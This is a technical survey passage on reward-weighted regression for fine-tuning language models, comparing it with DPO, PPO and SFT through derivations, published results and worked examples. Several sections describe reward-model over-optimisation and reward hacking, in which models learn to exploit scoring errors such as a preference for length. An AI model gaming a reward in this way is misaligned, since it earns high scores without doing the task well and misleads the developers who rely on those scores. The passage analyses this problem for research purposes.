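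$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising the left-hand side means minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the target.

Weighted regression minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, from the target to the policy, as in the derivation of AWR. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows the same steps for responses from the reference model, but keeps the division by $Z(x)$ that AWR leaves out.

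DPO fits the target from pairs of responses. Zhu and colleagues propose minimizing the squared difference between a token's log probability under the policy and under the target.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that these methods would find the same policy only with full data coverage and unlimited computation. Otherwise, the direction of the divergence matters. Suppose the target gives two good answers a probability of one half each. A policy that always gives the same one of them has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, in PPO's direction, but an infinite divergence in weighted regression's direction. PPO can therefore settle on one good answer, while weighted regression has to keep some probability on everything the target might produce.

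In experiments ranging from toy problems to full-size language models, Tajwar and colleagues found that settling on a few good answers usually worked better. Methods tended to do well if they used on-policy data or lowered the probability of poor responses, and offline RWR does neither. But the team also found that offline supervised methods can work well when the best responses are already likely under the reference model.

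### The data decide what the model stays close to

Weighted regression leads to the RLHF target only if the logged responses come from the reference model. If they come from another behaviour policy $\mu$, the same loss leads to the AWR target, with $\mu$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The starting model does not appear in that target, so the training objective does not keep the policy near it. The starting model still affects how far training gets in a limited number of steps and how the trained model responds to prompts unlike those in the log.

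The difference is clearest when every response in the log has the same score. The best policy under the RLHF goal is then the starting model, since moving away from it adds a penalty without increasing the reward. Weighted regression becomes plain SFT, so the model learns to write like whatever produced the log. If a weaker model wrote the responses, the new model will get worse. DPO has less of this problem because its loss includes the starting model's probabilities no matter who wrote the pairs.

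Online training only partly solves the problem. When AWR collects new responses in every round, it keeps the policy near the previous round's policy, but no constraint keeps it near the initial model. Zhu and colleagues found that AWR can be unstable in online training and attribute the instability to this changing reference policy.

In principle, developers could correct the weights by multiplying each one by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. This requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, which nobody knows when the logged responses come from a mix of sources. The ratio also becomes extreme for long responses. If the reference model gives each token 1.05 times the probability that the behaviour policy does, the ratio for a 200-token response is about 17,000.

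### An early test at NVIDIA

Hu and colleagues drew their log of about 100,000 samples from the instruction data they had already used for SFT and the human comparisons on which they had trained their reward model, including responses that people had rejected. They scored every sample with the reward model, then rescaled the scores over the whole set to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

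Three methods each trained the SFT model further. Filtering kept only responses with a score above 0. RWR used all the responses, with $\beta = 5$. Conditioning also used all the responses but wrote each one's score into the prompt, so that the finished model could be asked for a response with a score of 5. A fourth model was trained with PPO on the same prompts. GPT-4 then rated each model's answers to 160 new prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

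| Method | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts | Average | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | not reported |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| RWR | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

RWR came last on both sets of prompts. It also came last when people ranked the answers, although they placed filtering above SFT.

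One published example suggests why. When asked whether job creation or technological progress should have priority in an age of automation, the RWR model replied only "Technological progress", while the PPO model gave a numbered list of considerations. Short answers were at a disadvantage because the human reviewers looked for rich content, clear presentation and a friendly tone, and did not check whether answers were true, but a two-word answer to that question is poor by almost any standard.

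The test is weak evidence about weighting itself, because with $\beta = 5$ the weights hardly differed. RWR was therefore close to plain SFT on a log that included rejected responses. The SFT baseline had not trained on those responses, and Hu and colleagues did not run SFT on the same 100,000 samples, so their results cannot show whether the weights helped or hurt. Filtering separates good responses from bad ones much more sharply and did better than RWR with the same log, which suggests that the weighting was too weak. Conditioning probably did well because it marked which examples were bad.

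### Learning only from responses better than the model's own

Baheti and colleagues obtained better results by being more selective. Their method, A-LoL (advantage-leftover lunch), starts from an SFT model and adds a small network that predicts the average score of that model's responses to a prompt. A logged response's advantage is its score minus this prediction. A-LoL discards responses with a negative advantage and weights the rest by the advantage itself, not its exponential.

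AWR's baseline is the average reward of the policy that produced the log. A-LoL instead compares each logged response with what the model would have written, which reduces the risk of imitating a worse policy.

The full method also multiplies each weight by the ratio of the response's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model, and limits how far this ratio can move from 1. A "reference-free" version leaves the ratio out, which makes it a form of weighted regression.

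For the main test, Baheti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. DPO learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, while the weighted methods used only the preferred ones. A-LoL discarded about a third of these. The table gives average results from three runs on 8,207 test conversations, scored by a larger reward model than the one used in training.

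| Method | Average score | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.7 | 51 |
| Further SFT | 51.9 | 43 |
| Weights equal to the reward | 54.8 | 43 |
| A-LoL, reference-free | 56.4 | 41 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 67 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 17 |

DPO had the highest score, but its responses were also more than 50% longer than A-LoL's. GPT-4 rated A-LoL's responses more helpful than the preferred responses in the test data 54% of the time, and DPO's 41% of the time. The gap was smaller with human judges, 54% to 48%.

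The PPO model had learned to give very short, safe answers, and the researchers conclude that PPO needs a good starting model and a well-calibrated reward model. PPO's low score therefore does not show that offline methods are better than on-policy ones.

In a second experiment, Baheti and colleagues trained a small chatbot on much worse data, 87,000 Reddit replies that users had voted down. The reward was the sum of five scores for qualities such as fluency, safety and engagement. The starting model scored 2.87. Weighting each reply by its reward raised this to 2.93. Reference-free A-LoL, which discarded 48% of the downvoted replies, reached 3.13, almost as high as the 3.15 it reached with upvoted replies. If most of the rewards were near 3, the reward weights would have been nearly the same for all replies, which would explain why they helped so little.

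### Exponential weights against DPO

Du and colleagues went back to exponential weights. Their method, VAR (variational alignment with re-weighting), divides each weight by an estimate of $Z(x)$. A good estimate requires many responses to the same prompt, which most logs do not have. VAR therefore treats responses to other prompts in the training batch as answers to the current one. This is a crude substitute, and the weights may be far from those in the derivation. In one test, however, sampling eight responses to each prompt from the reference model did not improve the average result.

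Du and colleagues tested VAR on Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They first tried the Helpful and Harmless training data, but the reward models often scored the rejected response above the preferred one, which badly hurt VAR's performance. They switched to OffsetBias, a set of 8,500 samples designed to avoid common errors in reward models, such as a preference for long answers.

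The average reward on test conversations from the Helpful and Harmless dataset depended on whether the model had already gone through SFT:

| Model | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |

VAR's advantage without SFT makes sense because a model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned to answer requests. VAR trains it to do so by imitation, while DPO mainly changes which of two answers it is more likely to give. After SFT, the two methods were about equal on these Llama models, although VAR stayed ahead on Qwen.

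VAR also scored nearly as high as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an on-policy method that compares several new responses to each prompt. On Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO scored 68.2 and VAR 67.3, but a pass through the data took almost three hours with GRPO and 42 minutes with VAR.

The reward model that supplied the training weights also produced all these scores, so a language model could score well by learning the reward model's mistakes. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, also rated VAR above DPO for most models.

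Another problem is that Du and colleagues did not report a result for plain SFT on the same data in their test on general benchmarks. They trained VAR on the highest-rated of four responses to each prompt, and Qwen2.5 7B averaged 68.4 with VAR and 57.4 with DPO. Selecting the best responses may have mattered more than weighting them.

### Fresh responses in every round

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, used weighted regression online. In each round, the current model writes several responses to a prompt, another language model scores them, and the average score for the prompt serves as the baseline. The weight of a response is

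$$w = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\kappa} \exp\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that wrote the response and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly training keeps the policy near the starting model rather than the latest one. Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) can make this correction because it has the probabilities of the responses it just generated.

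He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on three tasks and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's responses with those of the starting model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won. RLOO is a simpler on-policy alternative to PPO.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67 | 81 | 78 |
| Online DPO | 78 | 90 | 84 |
| PPO | 66 | 73 | 82 |
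| RLOO | 80 | 88 | 85 |
| Online filtering | 98 | 88 | 84 |
| DAR | 98 | 93 | 86 |

DAR came first on all three tasks, but online filtering, a much simpler method that applies SFT to the best of several fresh responses, was usually close behind. On summaries the two were practically equal, although the filtering model's texts averaged 409 characters and DAR's averaged 250.

The similarity makes sense given DAR's settings. He and colleagues rescaled the advantages to a standard deviation of 1, and in their helpfulness tests a temperature of $\beta = 0.05$ and a maximum weight of 20 worked best. If we ignore the correction for the starting model, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the maximum weight, and one equally far below average gets a weight of 0.05. DAR therefore gives most above-average responses the maximum weight and almost ignores the rest. The NVIDIA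 team's temperature, also applied to rescaled scores, was 100 times higher.

### Comparisons from 2026

The studies above usually changed the data and the loss at the same time. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) kept the source of the data fixed. A strong model wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 maths problems, and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, learned from these solutions with several different losses.

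Before training, the smaller model solved 94.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Accuracy fell to between 87% and 88% after SFT on all solutions, SFT on correct solutions only, or training with a loss whose weights were linear in the reward. These three methods also changed the model's parameters in almost the same direction. DPO kept accuracy at about 94%, as did GRPO with fresh responses.

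This is a clear case of imitation making a capable model worse. It is weaker evidence that DPO has a better loss. Nikolich and colleagues trained DPO with a learning rate ten times lower and on about 1,800 pairs, compared with about 75,000 single solutions for the other methods. DPO may therefore have preserved the model's abilities largely because it changed the model less. The small number of pairs also suggests that few problems had both correct and incorrect solutions, in which case weighting the solutions could have had little effect. None of the losses used exponential weights.

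Fresh data made a large difference in *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to judge computer code. One group of models learned from a fixed set of high-scoring responses, while another repeatedly generated new responses and learned from the good ones. Both used filtering, so the main difference was where the responses came from. The group with fresh responses did better by 13.6% at 1.5 billion parameters and by 8.6% at 14 billion, so larger models may lose less from learning offline.

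Model size can even reverse the ranking of methods. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested SFT, DPO and several other methods, but not weighted regression, on Qwen2.5 models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 54.4% of the GSM8K problems after SFT and 49.1% after DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 75.8% before this training, 76.4% after SFT and 83.9% after DPO. SFT used the solutions supplied with the problems, while DPO used pairs of the model's own responses. The larger model may have had little left to learn from the supplied solutions.

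Another 2026 result is more encouraging for methods that use a reward model. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with an iterative version that repeatedly generates new responses and uses a separate reward model to select the preference pairs. The iterative version performed better, even though its reward model was trained on the same comparisons as ordinary DPO. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the reward model, which was more accurate on new responses than the preferences implied by a DPO policy. When they used the reward model's outputs in an offline method, it performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less time to train. RWR also uses a separate reward model, so it could benefit from the same accuracy without generating new responses.

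### Why the results differ

The most important difference seems to be how good the logged responses are compared with the model's own. Pretrained models that cannot yet answer requests gain a lot from imitation. VAR raised Llama 3.1 8B's average reward from 37.7 to 62.1. Qwen3-4B, which was already good at school maths, lost more than six percentage points by imitating a stronger model. A-LoL's baseline addresses this problem directly, and DAR avoids it by learning from responses the model has just written.

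Normalisation and temperature determine how well the weights separate good responses from bad ones. The NVIDIA team compared scores across all prompts, so an average answer to an easy prompt could outweigh an excellent answer to a hard one. Their high temperature then removed most of the remaining differences between weights. A-LoL and DAR compared each response with a baseline for its own prompt and gave poor responses little or no weight.

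How much the weights add once the responses are good is less clear. In Baheti and colleagues' main test, weighting by the reward gained 2.9 points over further SFT, and reference-free A-LoL gained another 1.6. Both gains were smaller than the 7.2 points that further SFT on the preferred responses had already added. Nikolich and colleagues found no significant gain from weighting. Developers who want to know whether weighting helps should therefore compare it with plain SFT on the same responses, and with filtering, before comparing it with DPO or PPO.

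## What the weight should measure: reward, advantage and error

A logged reward depends on how well the policy acted, how difficult the situation was, chance, and mistakes in the scoring. Exponential weights magnify the effects of all four. Subtracting a baseline removes most of the effect of difficulty, which matters even more for language models than for robots, but it doesn't remove the effects of chance or scoring mistakes.

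### What a baseline changes

The baseline cancels if each situation has its own separate probabilities, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every situation, so the situations compete for influence. Up to a constant, the RWR loss is

$$\sum_s d_\mu(s)\, Z(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad Z(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[\exp(r(s,a)/\beta)\big]$$

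Each situation counts in proportion to $Z(s)$, the average weight of its logged actions.

Suppose a log has two responses to each of two prompts. The responses to the easy prompt score 3 and 4, and the responses to the hard prompt score −1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the weights are 20.1 and 54.6 for the easy prompt and 0.37 and 1 for the hard one. The easy prompt gets 98% of the total weight, and even its worse response counts 20 times as much as the better response to the hard prompt. If each prompt's mean score is subtracted first, the two responses to each prompt have weights of 0.61 and 1.65, so each prompt gets half of the total.

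A large enough network would eventually learn both prompts, but fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes through the data, before the hard prompt has had much effect on the model. Robots have the same problem within a single attempt. A walking robot's expected return is high while it is upright and low when it is about to fall, so RWR learns little about how to recover.

AWR also weights situations unequally. If the advantages in a situation are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average weight is $\exp(\sigma^2/2\beta^2)$. At $\beta = 1$, a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 counts 6.5 times as much as one with a standard deviation of 0.5. This unequal weighting may be useful, since responses of nearly equal quality provide little information about what to prefer.

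When Peng and colleagues removed only the baseline from AWR, performance dropped noticeably. Uneven weighting of situations may not explain the whole drop, because AWR also caps its weights. If most raw returns are high enough to reach the cap, the weights become equal and training becomes plain imitation.

The closest test on a language model compared A-LoL with R-LoL, a variant that Baheti and colleagues weighted by reward instead of advantage. R-LoL scored 55.1 on the Helpful and Harmless conversations and 2.91 on the downvoted Reddit replies, while A-LoL scored 57.3 and 3.14. A-LoL also discards responses with a negative advantage, so its gains are not due to the baseline alone, although the baseline provides the zero point that this filtering requires.

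### Scores from different prompts

A reward model can give very different scores to responses to two equally difficult prompts, because training on comparisons leaves one constant per prompt undetermined. In RWR, adding a constant $c(x)$ to a prompt's rewards multiplies all of its weights by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$. At $\beta = 1$, a constant of 3 makes a prompt count about 20 times as much, though no human judgement supports the difference. By contrast, a robot's score of 1 for lifting a cup means the same in every situation. The case for a baseline is therefore stronger for language models than for the robots on which researchers first tested it.

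In practice, reward models' scores differ greatly between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined six open reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness. Differences between prompts, rather than between responses to the same prompt, accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores, but almost none of the variance in the human ratings.

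Rescaling the scores over the whole dataset does not solve the problem, because it subtracts the same mean from every score and divides by the same standard deviation. Differences between prompts therefore shrink by the same factor as differences within them. In the example with two prompts, the easy prompt's share of the weight falls from 98% to 87%, but only because dividing by the standard deviation of 2.06 has the same effect as raising $\beta$ to 2.06. This also reduces the weight of each prompt's better response from 2.7 to 1.6 times that of the worse one.

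How much the constants matter depends on the temperature. Suppose half the variance of the rescaled scores lies between prompts and, among prompt means, one prompt is one standard deviation above average and another is one below. The first prompt has about 4 times the weight of the second at $\beta = 1$, and about 1,200 times at $\beta = 0.2$. At the NVIDIA team's $\beta = 5$ the ratio is only 1.3, so the constants probably explain little of RWR's poor result there.

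Subtracting the prompt's own mean removes the constant completely, but this requires several responses to each prompt. If the log contains only one, its score is the mean, so its advantage is zero and its weight is 1, as in plain SFT. A-LoL avoids this by using a network that predicts the average score, and DAR avoids it by generating several new responses.

Dividing by $Z(x)$, as Du and colleagues do in VAR, also cancels the constant. The rewards of responses they borrow from other prompts include the same constant, because the reward model scores those responses as answers to the current prompt. But their estimate of $Z(x)$ multiplies each term by the reference model's probability of the response, which is usually tiny for a response written for a different prompt. As the formula is written, the term for the response being weighted can therefore dominate the estimate, and then its reward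 cancels too.

Some of the differences in reward between prompts reflect real differences in response quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had six reward models each select the best 30% of 1,512 responses from HelpSteer, an older dataset with ratings from 0 to 4. The selected responses had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting a baseline for each prompt, calculated from separate reference responses, lowered the average for all six models by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The models' average scores for each prompt had correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human ratings, so the raw scores helped identify prompts with good answers.

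This is a good reason to use raw scores for selecting responses, but a weaker one for using them as training weights. Selecting mostly from prompts that already have good answers raises the average rating of the selection. But the trained model must also answer the other prompts, and for those it needs to learn which responses are better. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to train models on data selected with and without the baseline. They found no difference between the models, and neither was clearly better than the starting model.

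The drawback of comparing responses only with each other is that AWR gives the best logged answer to a prompt a high weight even if every logged answer is worse than what the starting model would write. A-LoL would discard them all.

Developers could also fix the constants when they train the reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its responses. The larger of these models selected responses with ratings 0.12 points higher than those selected by a model trained only on the differences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes asking people to compare responses to different prompts. If scores are normally distributed, such pairs tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more accurate.

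### When a bad decision turns out well

Because AWR judges an action mainly by one recorded attempt, a bad decision followed by good luck can get a large weight. If an action appears many times in the log, its average weight determines the new policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(G/\beta) \mid s, a\big]$$

Averaging the exponentials gives an unusually high return much more influence than an equally unusual low one. For normally distributed returns with variance $\sigma^2$, an action's average weight is the same as if it always returned $Q + \sigma^2/2\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, an action that always returns 1 has a weight of 2.7, while one whose returns average 0 with a standard deviation of 2 has an average weight of 7.4. Training would therefore favor the worse action, and more strongly at lower temperatures.

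*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a similar problem with return conditioning, which works like the NVIDIA team's conditioning on scores. In the paper's gambling example, one action always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time, but its large losses bring its average down to −2.5. A policy that imitates the attempts with a return of 1 takes this gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, no matter how much data it is trained on. If a log contained the two actions equally often, RWR at $\beta = 1$ would also gamble a third of the time. Weights based on each action's average return would reduce this to 3%.

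In their experiments, a return-conditioned policy averaged −0.02 on this task, while a method that learns action values reached the maximum of 1. Paster and colleagues also reached 1 by sorting the attempts into groups that do not depend on chance events and replacing each attempt's return with its group's average. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that such groups can still contain information about chance events that the policy cannot reproduce.

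Even when luck affects the rewards, the trained policy can do better than the log. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener et al., 2022) gives an example with two actions. Suppose the good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the log, and the bad one succeeds 10% of the time. Each action then accounts for half the successes, so a policy that imitates successes chooses each half the time. It succeeds in 50% of its attempts, compared with 18% in the log and 90% for always choosing the good action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning can find a near-optimal policy if the environment is almost deterministic and the log contains the desired return often enough.

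*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate when the reward is 0 or 1, even in a random environment. Imitation is riskier when returns are graded. In the paper's simulated example, imitating only attempts with returns above a fairly high threshold worked well, but an even higher threshold favoured actions with variable returns and poor averages. Exponential weights at a low temperature have much the same effect as a high threshold. If the weights are instead proportional to a non-negative return, an action's average weight is proportional to its average return, so luck adds noise but no systematic preference for risky actions.

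When a language model writes a single response, all the randomness comes from the policy, so there is no luck of this kind. As Russo notes, a policy that perfectly imitates the successful responses will therefore reproduce their distribution, which is not true of a robot that succeeded partly by luck.

Agents that use tools or talk to people do not have this protection. An agent might book the first flight it finds without checking others, and score well because that flight happened to be the cheapest. Exponential weights would reinforce the shortcut. If every turn gets the reward of the whole conversation, as in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, a poor question gets credit when the user happens to reply helpfully. That method's weights are proportional to the reward, so such errors in credit should mostly average out with enough data.

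A noisy grader has a similar effect even for single responses, since the same text might score 3 one time and 5 the next. Kinds of responses that the grader rates inconsistently would get more weight than they deserve. Developers can grade a logged response again, which is not possible with a robot's attempt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings of each response from Claude models. Averaging does not correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

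### Errors in the score

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error, $r = q + e$. For responses to one prompt, let $q$ and $e$ be independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. Exponential weights then raise average quality by $\sigma_q^2/\beta$ and the average error by $\sigma_e^2/\beta$. The real share of the gain in score is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

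If quality and scoring error have equal variances, only half the rise in average score is a rise in quality, whatever the temperature. With both variances at 1 and $\beta = 1$, the average score rises by 2 and quality by 1. The target policy's KL divergence from the behaviour policy is then 1 nat. At the same divergence, perfect scores would have raised quality by 1.41.

Equal variances are a bad but realistic case. A reward model with this much error would rank two responses correctly 75% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were slightly less accurate at predicting new labelers' preferences, although some of their wrong predictions reflect disagreement among the labelers.

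A trained model cannot reproduce random errors in the reward, which vary from one response to the next, so its new responses will score lower than the weighted log suggested. If the error is systematic and the reward model overrates a whole type of response, the trained model can learn to write that type, and the same reward model will overrate the new responses too. Length is a well-known example. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that people often prefer more detailed responses, which are usually longer, so reward models can learn to favour length itself.

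Everything so far assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. If the error distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the frequency of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially, the average of $\exp(e/\beta)$ is infinite and the target policy is no longer well defined. In a real log the average is finite, but one error can dominate it. For example, suppose a log has 1,000 responses with normally distributed scores (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and one garbled response that the reward model mistakenly scores at 12. At $\beta = 1$, the garbled response gets 99% of the total weight. Capping each weight at 20, as DAR does, would reduce its share to about 1%.

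When errors in the scores are heavy-tailed, lowering the temperature can raise the average score while quality falls back toward the log's average, because the highest-scoring responses are mostly those with the largest overestimates. Offline training limits this problem because weighted regression can reinforce only the overrated responses already in the log, whereas an on-policy method keeps generating new ones.

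Researchers call this problem reward-model over-optimization. They usually measure it by scoring the trained model with a second reward model not used in training, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. The survey suggests combining several reward models to estimate how uncertain a score is.

Few such measurements exist for weighted regression on language models, but VAR's trouble with incorrect scores and some related results suggest the problem is real. In *GDRO* (2026), which trains image generators with exponential reward weights, one model reached a reward of 0.85 for rendering text correctly even though its images had collapsed. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used exponential weights based on an inaccurate reward to choose among 50 candidate answers. The error was lowest at an intermediate temperature and rose at lower temperatures,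 because sharper selection amplified the reward's inaccuracy.

Conservative offline training may not protect a model from reward hacking, which means earning high scores without doing the task well, when the model later trains online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained reasoning models offline by DPO with three values of $\beta$, then trained them online with rewards from several reward models. More conservative offline training made the models more prone to reward hacking.

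### One weight for every token

Even an accurate score for a whole response does not show which parts of it were good. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a maths problem. It sets up the right equation, which raises the chance to 80%, then makes an arithmetic slip that lowers it to 10%, and then gives a wrong answer. The advantages of the three steps are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.1, which sum to −0.5 for the whole response. At $\beta = 0.5$, weighting the response as a whole gives every token a weight of 0.37, whereas weighting each step separately gives 1.82 for the equation, 0.25 for the slip and 0.82 for the final answer.

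A single weight per response can still work with enough data, because good steps appear more often in high-scoring responses. But logged responses rarely share more than a few opening words, so the network must generalise across similar steps in different texts. It is also harder to tell which step produced the score when responses are longer.

Developers could estimate token-level advantages by generating several continuations from each point in a response and counting how many succeed. This takes far more computation than scoring each logged response once, and the data would no longer be fixed.

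Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, found a cheaper way for problems with known answers. They give a frozen copy of the starting model $\pi_0$ the correct answer $c$ and use its probability for each logged token as that token's weight. By Bayes' rule, the weight is

$$\pi_0(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) = \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{\pi_0(c \mid x, y_{\le t})}{\pi_0(c \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

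The fraction is greater than 1 if the token makes the correct answer more likely, much like an exponentiated advantage. The other factor is less helpful, since it favours tokens that were already likely under the model. The method improved on SFT in maths and programming. In one version, Hu, Zhou and colleagues also subtract the average weight within each response, another form of baseline, because difficult problems can shift all the weights together.

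More detailed credit does not always help much. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools with arguments in the user's language. One of their rewards scored each argument separately, but online reinforcement learning still brought only small gains over SFT, mostly on unfamiliar tools. Dividing the credit may help less with tool calls than with long reasoning, because tool calls are short.

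Length also affects training directly, because the loss adds up the log probabilities of all tokens. With equal weights, a 400-token response contributes ten times as many terms as a 40-token one. Dividing by length corrects this but changes the target policy, because each response's effective weight becomes $w/|y|$. If both responses had the same score and were equally common in the logged data, the target would make the shorter one ten times as likely.

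Weighted regression tends to keep responses near the lengths in the log. In the main test of Baheti and colleagues, the preferred responses in the test data had an average length of 47, and models trained with reward or advantage weights wrote somewhat shorter ones. DPO's responses were much longer, averaging 91 without the reference model. A reward model that favours length would still shift weighted regression toward the longest logged responses. Subtracting a baseline would not prevent this, because long and short responses to the same prompt have the same baseline.

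## Temperature: how sharply to favour the best examples

The temperature $\beta$ sets how far the trained policy should move from the logged behaviour and how many logged examples have a real influence on training. At a low temperature, the target is a much better policy, but training relies on a small part of the log to reach it. At a high temperature, nearly every example influences training, but the policy hardly improves. Robotics researchers have handled this trade-off in several ways, and most of their solutions, though not the oldest, should also work for language models.

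### How many examples still count

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that a weighted set is worth:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all $n$ weights are the same and approaches 1 when one example has nearly all the weight. Three responses with scores of 2, 0 and −2 have an effective sample size of 2.7 at $\beta = 5$ but only 1.3 at $\beta = 1$.

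A small effective sample size makes training noisy. Each training step averages the gradients, the parameter changes that would best fit each example, over a batch. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the variance of a weighted average is roughly the variance for a single example divided by $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$, as long as the weights and gradients are only weakly related. A batch of 256 examples with an effective sample size of 10 is then about as noisy as an ordinary batch of 10.

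If the scores are normally distributed, both effects of the temperature have simple formulas. Let the responses to a prompt have scores with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying their density by the weight $\exp(r/\beta)$ and completing the square gives

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(r-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{r}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\frac{(r - m - \sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

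The target policy's scores are therefore also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean that is higher by $\sigma^2/\beta$. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, which comes to $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. For a large log, the effective share of the data is

$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}{n} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[w]^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{\exp(2m/\beta + \sigma^2/\beta^2)}{\exp(2m/\beta + 2\sigma^2/\beta^2)} = \exp\left(-\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}\right) = \exp(-2 D_{\mathrm{KL}})$$

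| β/σ | Gain in mean score | KL divergence (nats) | Effective share | Effective examples out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 σ | 0.02 | 96% | 96,000 |
| 1 | 1 σ | 0.5 | 37% | 37,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 σ | 2 | 1.8% | 1,800 |

The effect of the temperature $\beta$ depends only on its ratio to the standard deviation of the scores, $\sigma$. A temperature of 1 has little effect when the standard deviation is 0.2, but when it is 3, the same temperature reduces the effective sample size to about one example in 8,000. Temperatures from different studies can therefore be compared only if the spread of the scores is known.

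More data helps only a little. If training needs at least 1,000 effective examples, a log of 100,000 examples allows a gain of about 2.1 standard deviations, and a log ten times as large allows 2.6.

### Where the formula fails

The average squared weight depends mostly on responses whose scores lie about $2\sigma^2/\beta$ above the mean. At $\beta = \sigma/2$ that is four standard deviations, and only one response in 32,000 scores higher. A log of 1,000 responses will usually contain none. Its effective sample size will typically be around 50, although the formula gives 18, because the best responses in the target are missing from the log and the weights therefore look more even than they should.

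The problem is worse for a single prompt with only a few responses. The best of eight responses is on average only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so no temperature can produce a typical gain of 2 standard deviations. For 1,000 examples at $\beta = \sigma/3$, the formula gives an $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of 0.1, which is impossible because $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is never below 1. Developers should therefore calculate $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ from the actual weights.

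If scores are not normally distributed, the effective sample size can be much smaller or much larger. It is about 1 in the earlier example, where a garbled response took 99% of the weight. With pass-or-fail rewards, the effective share never falls below the share of correct responses, however low the temperature. If 30% of the logged solutions to maths problems are correct, the effective share is 79% at $\beta = 1$ and levels off at 30% as the temperature falls. Very low temperatures are therefore much safer with pass-or-fail rewards than with a reward model's scores.

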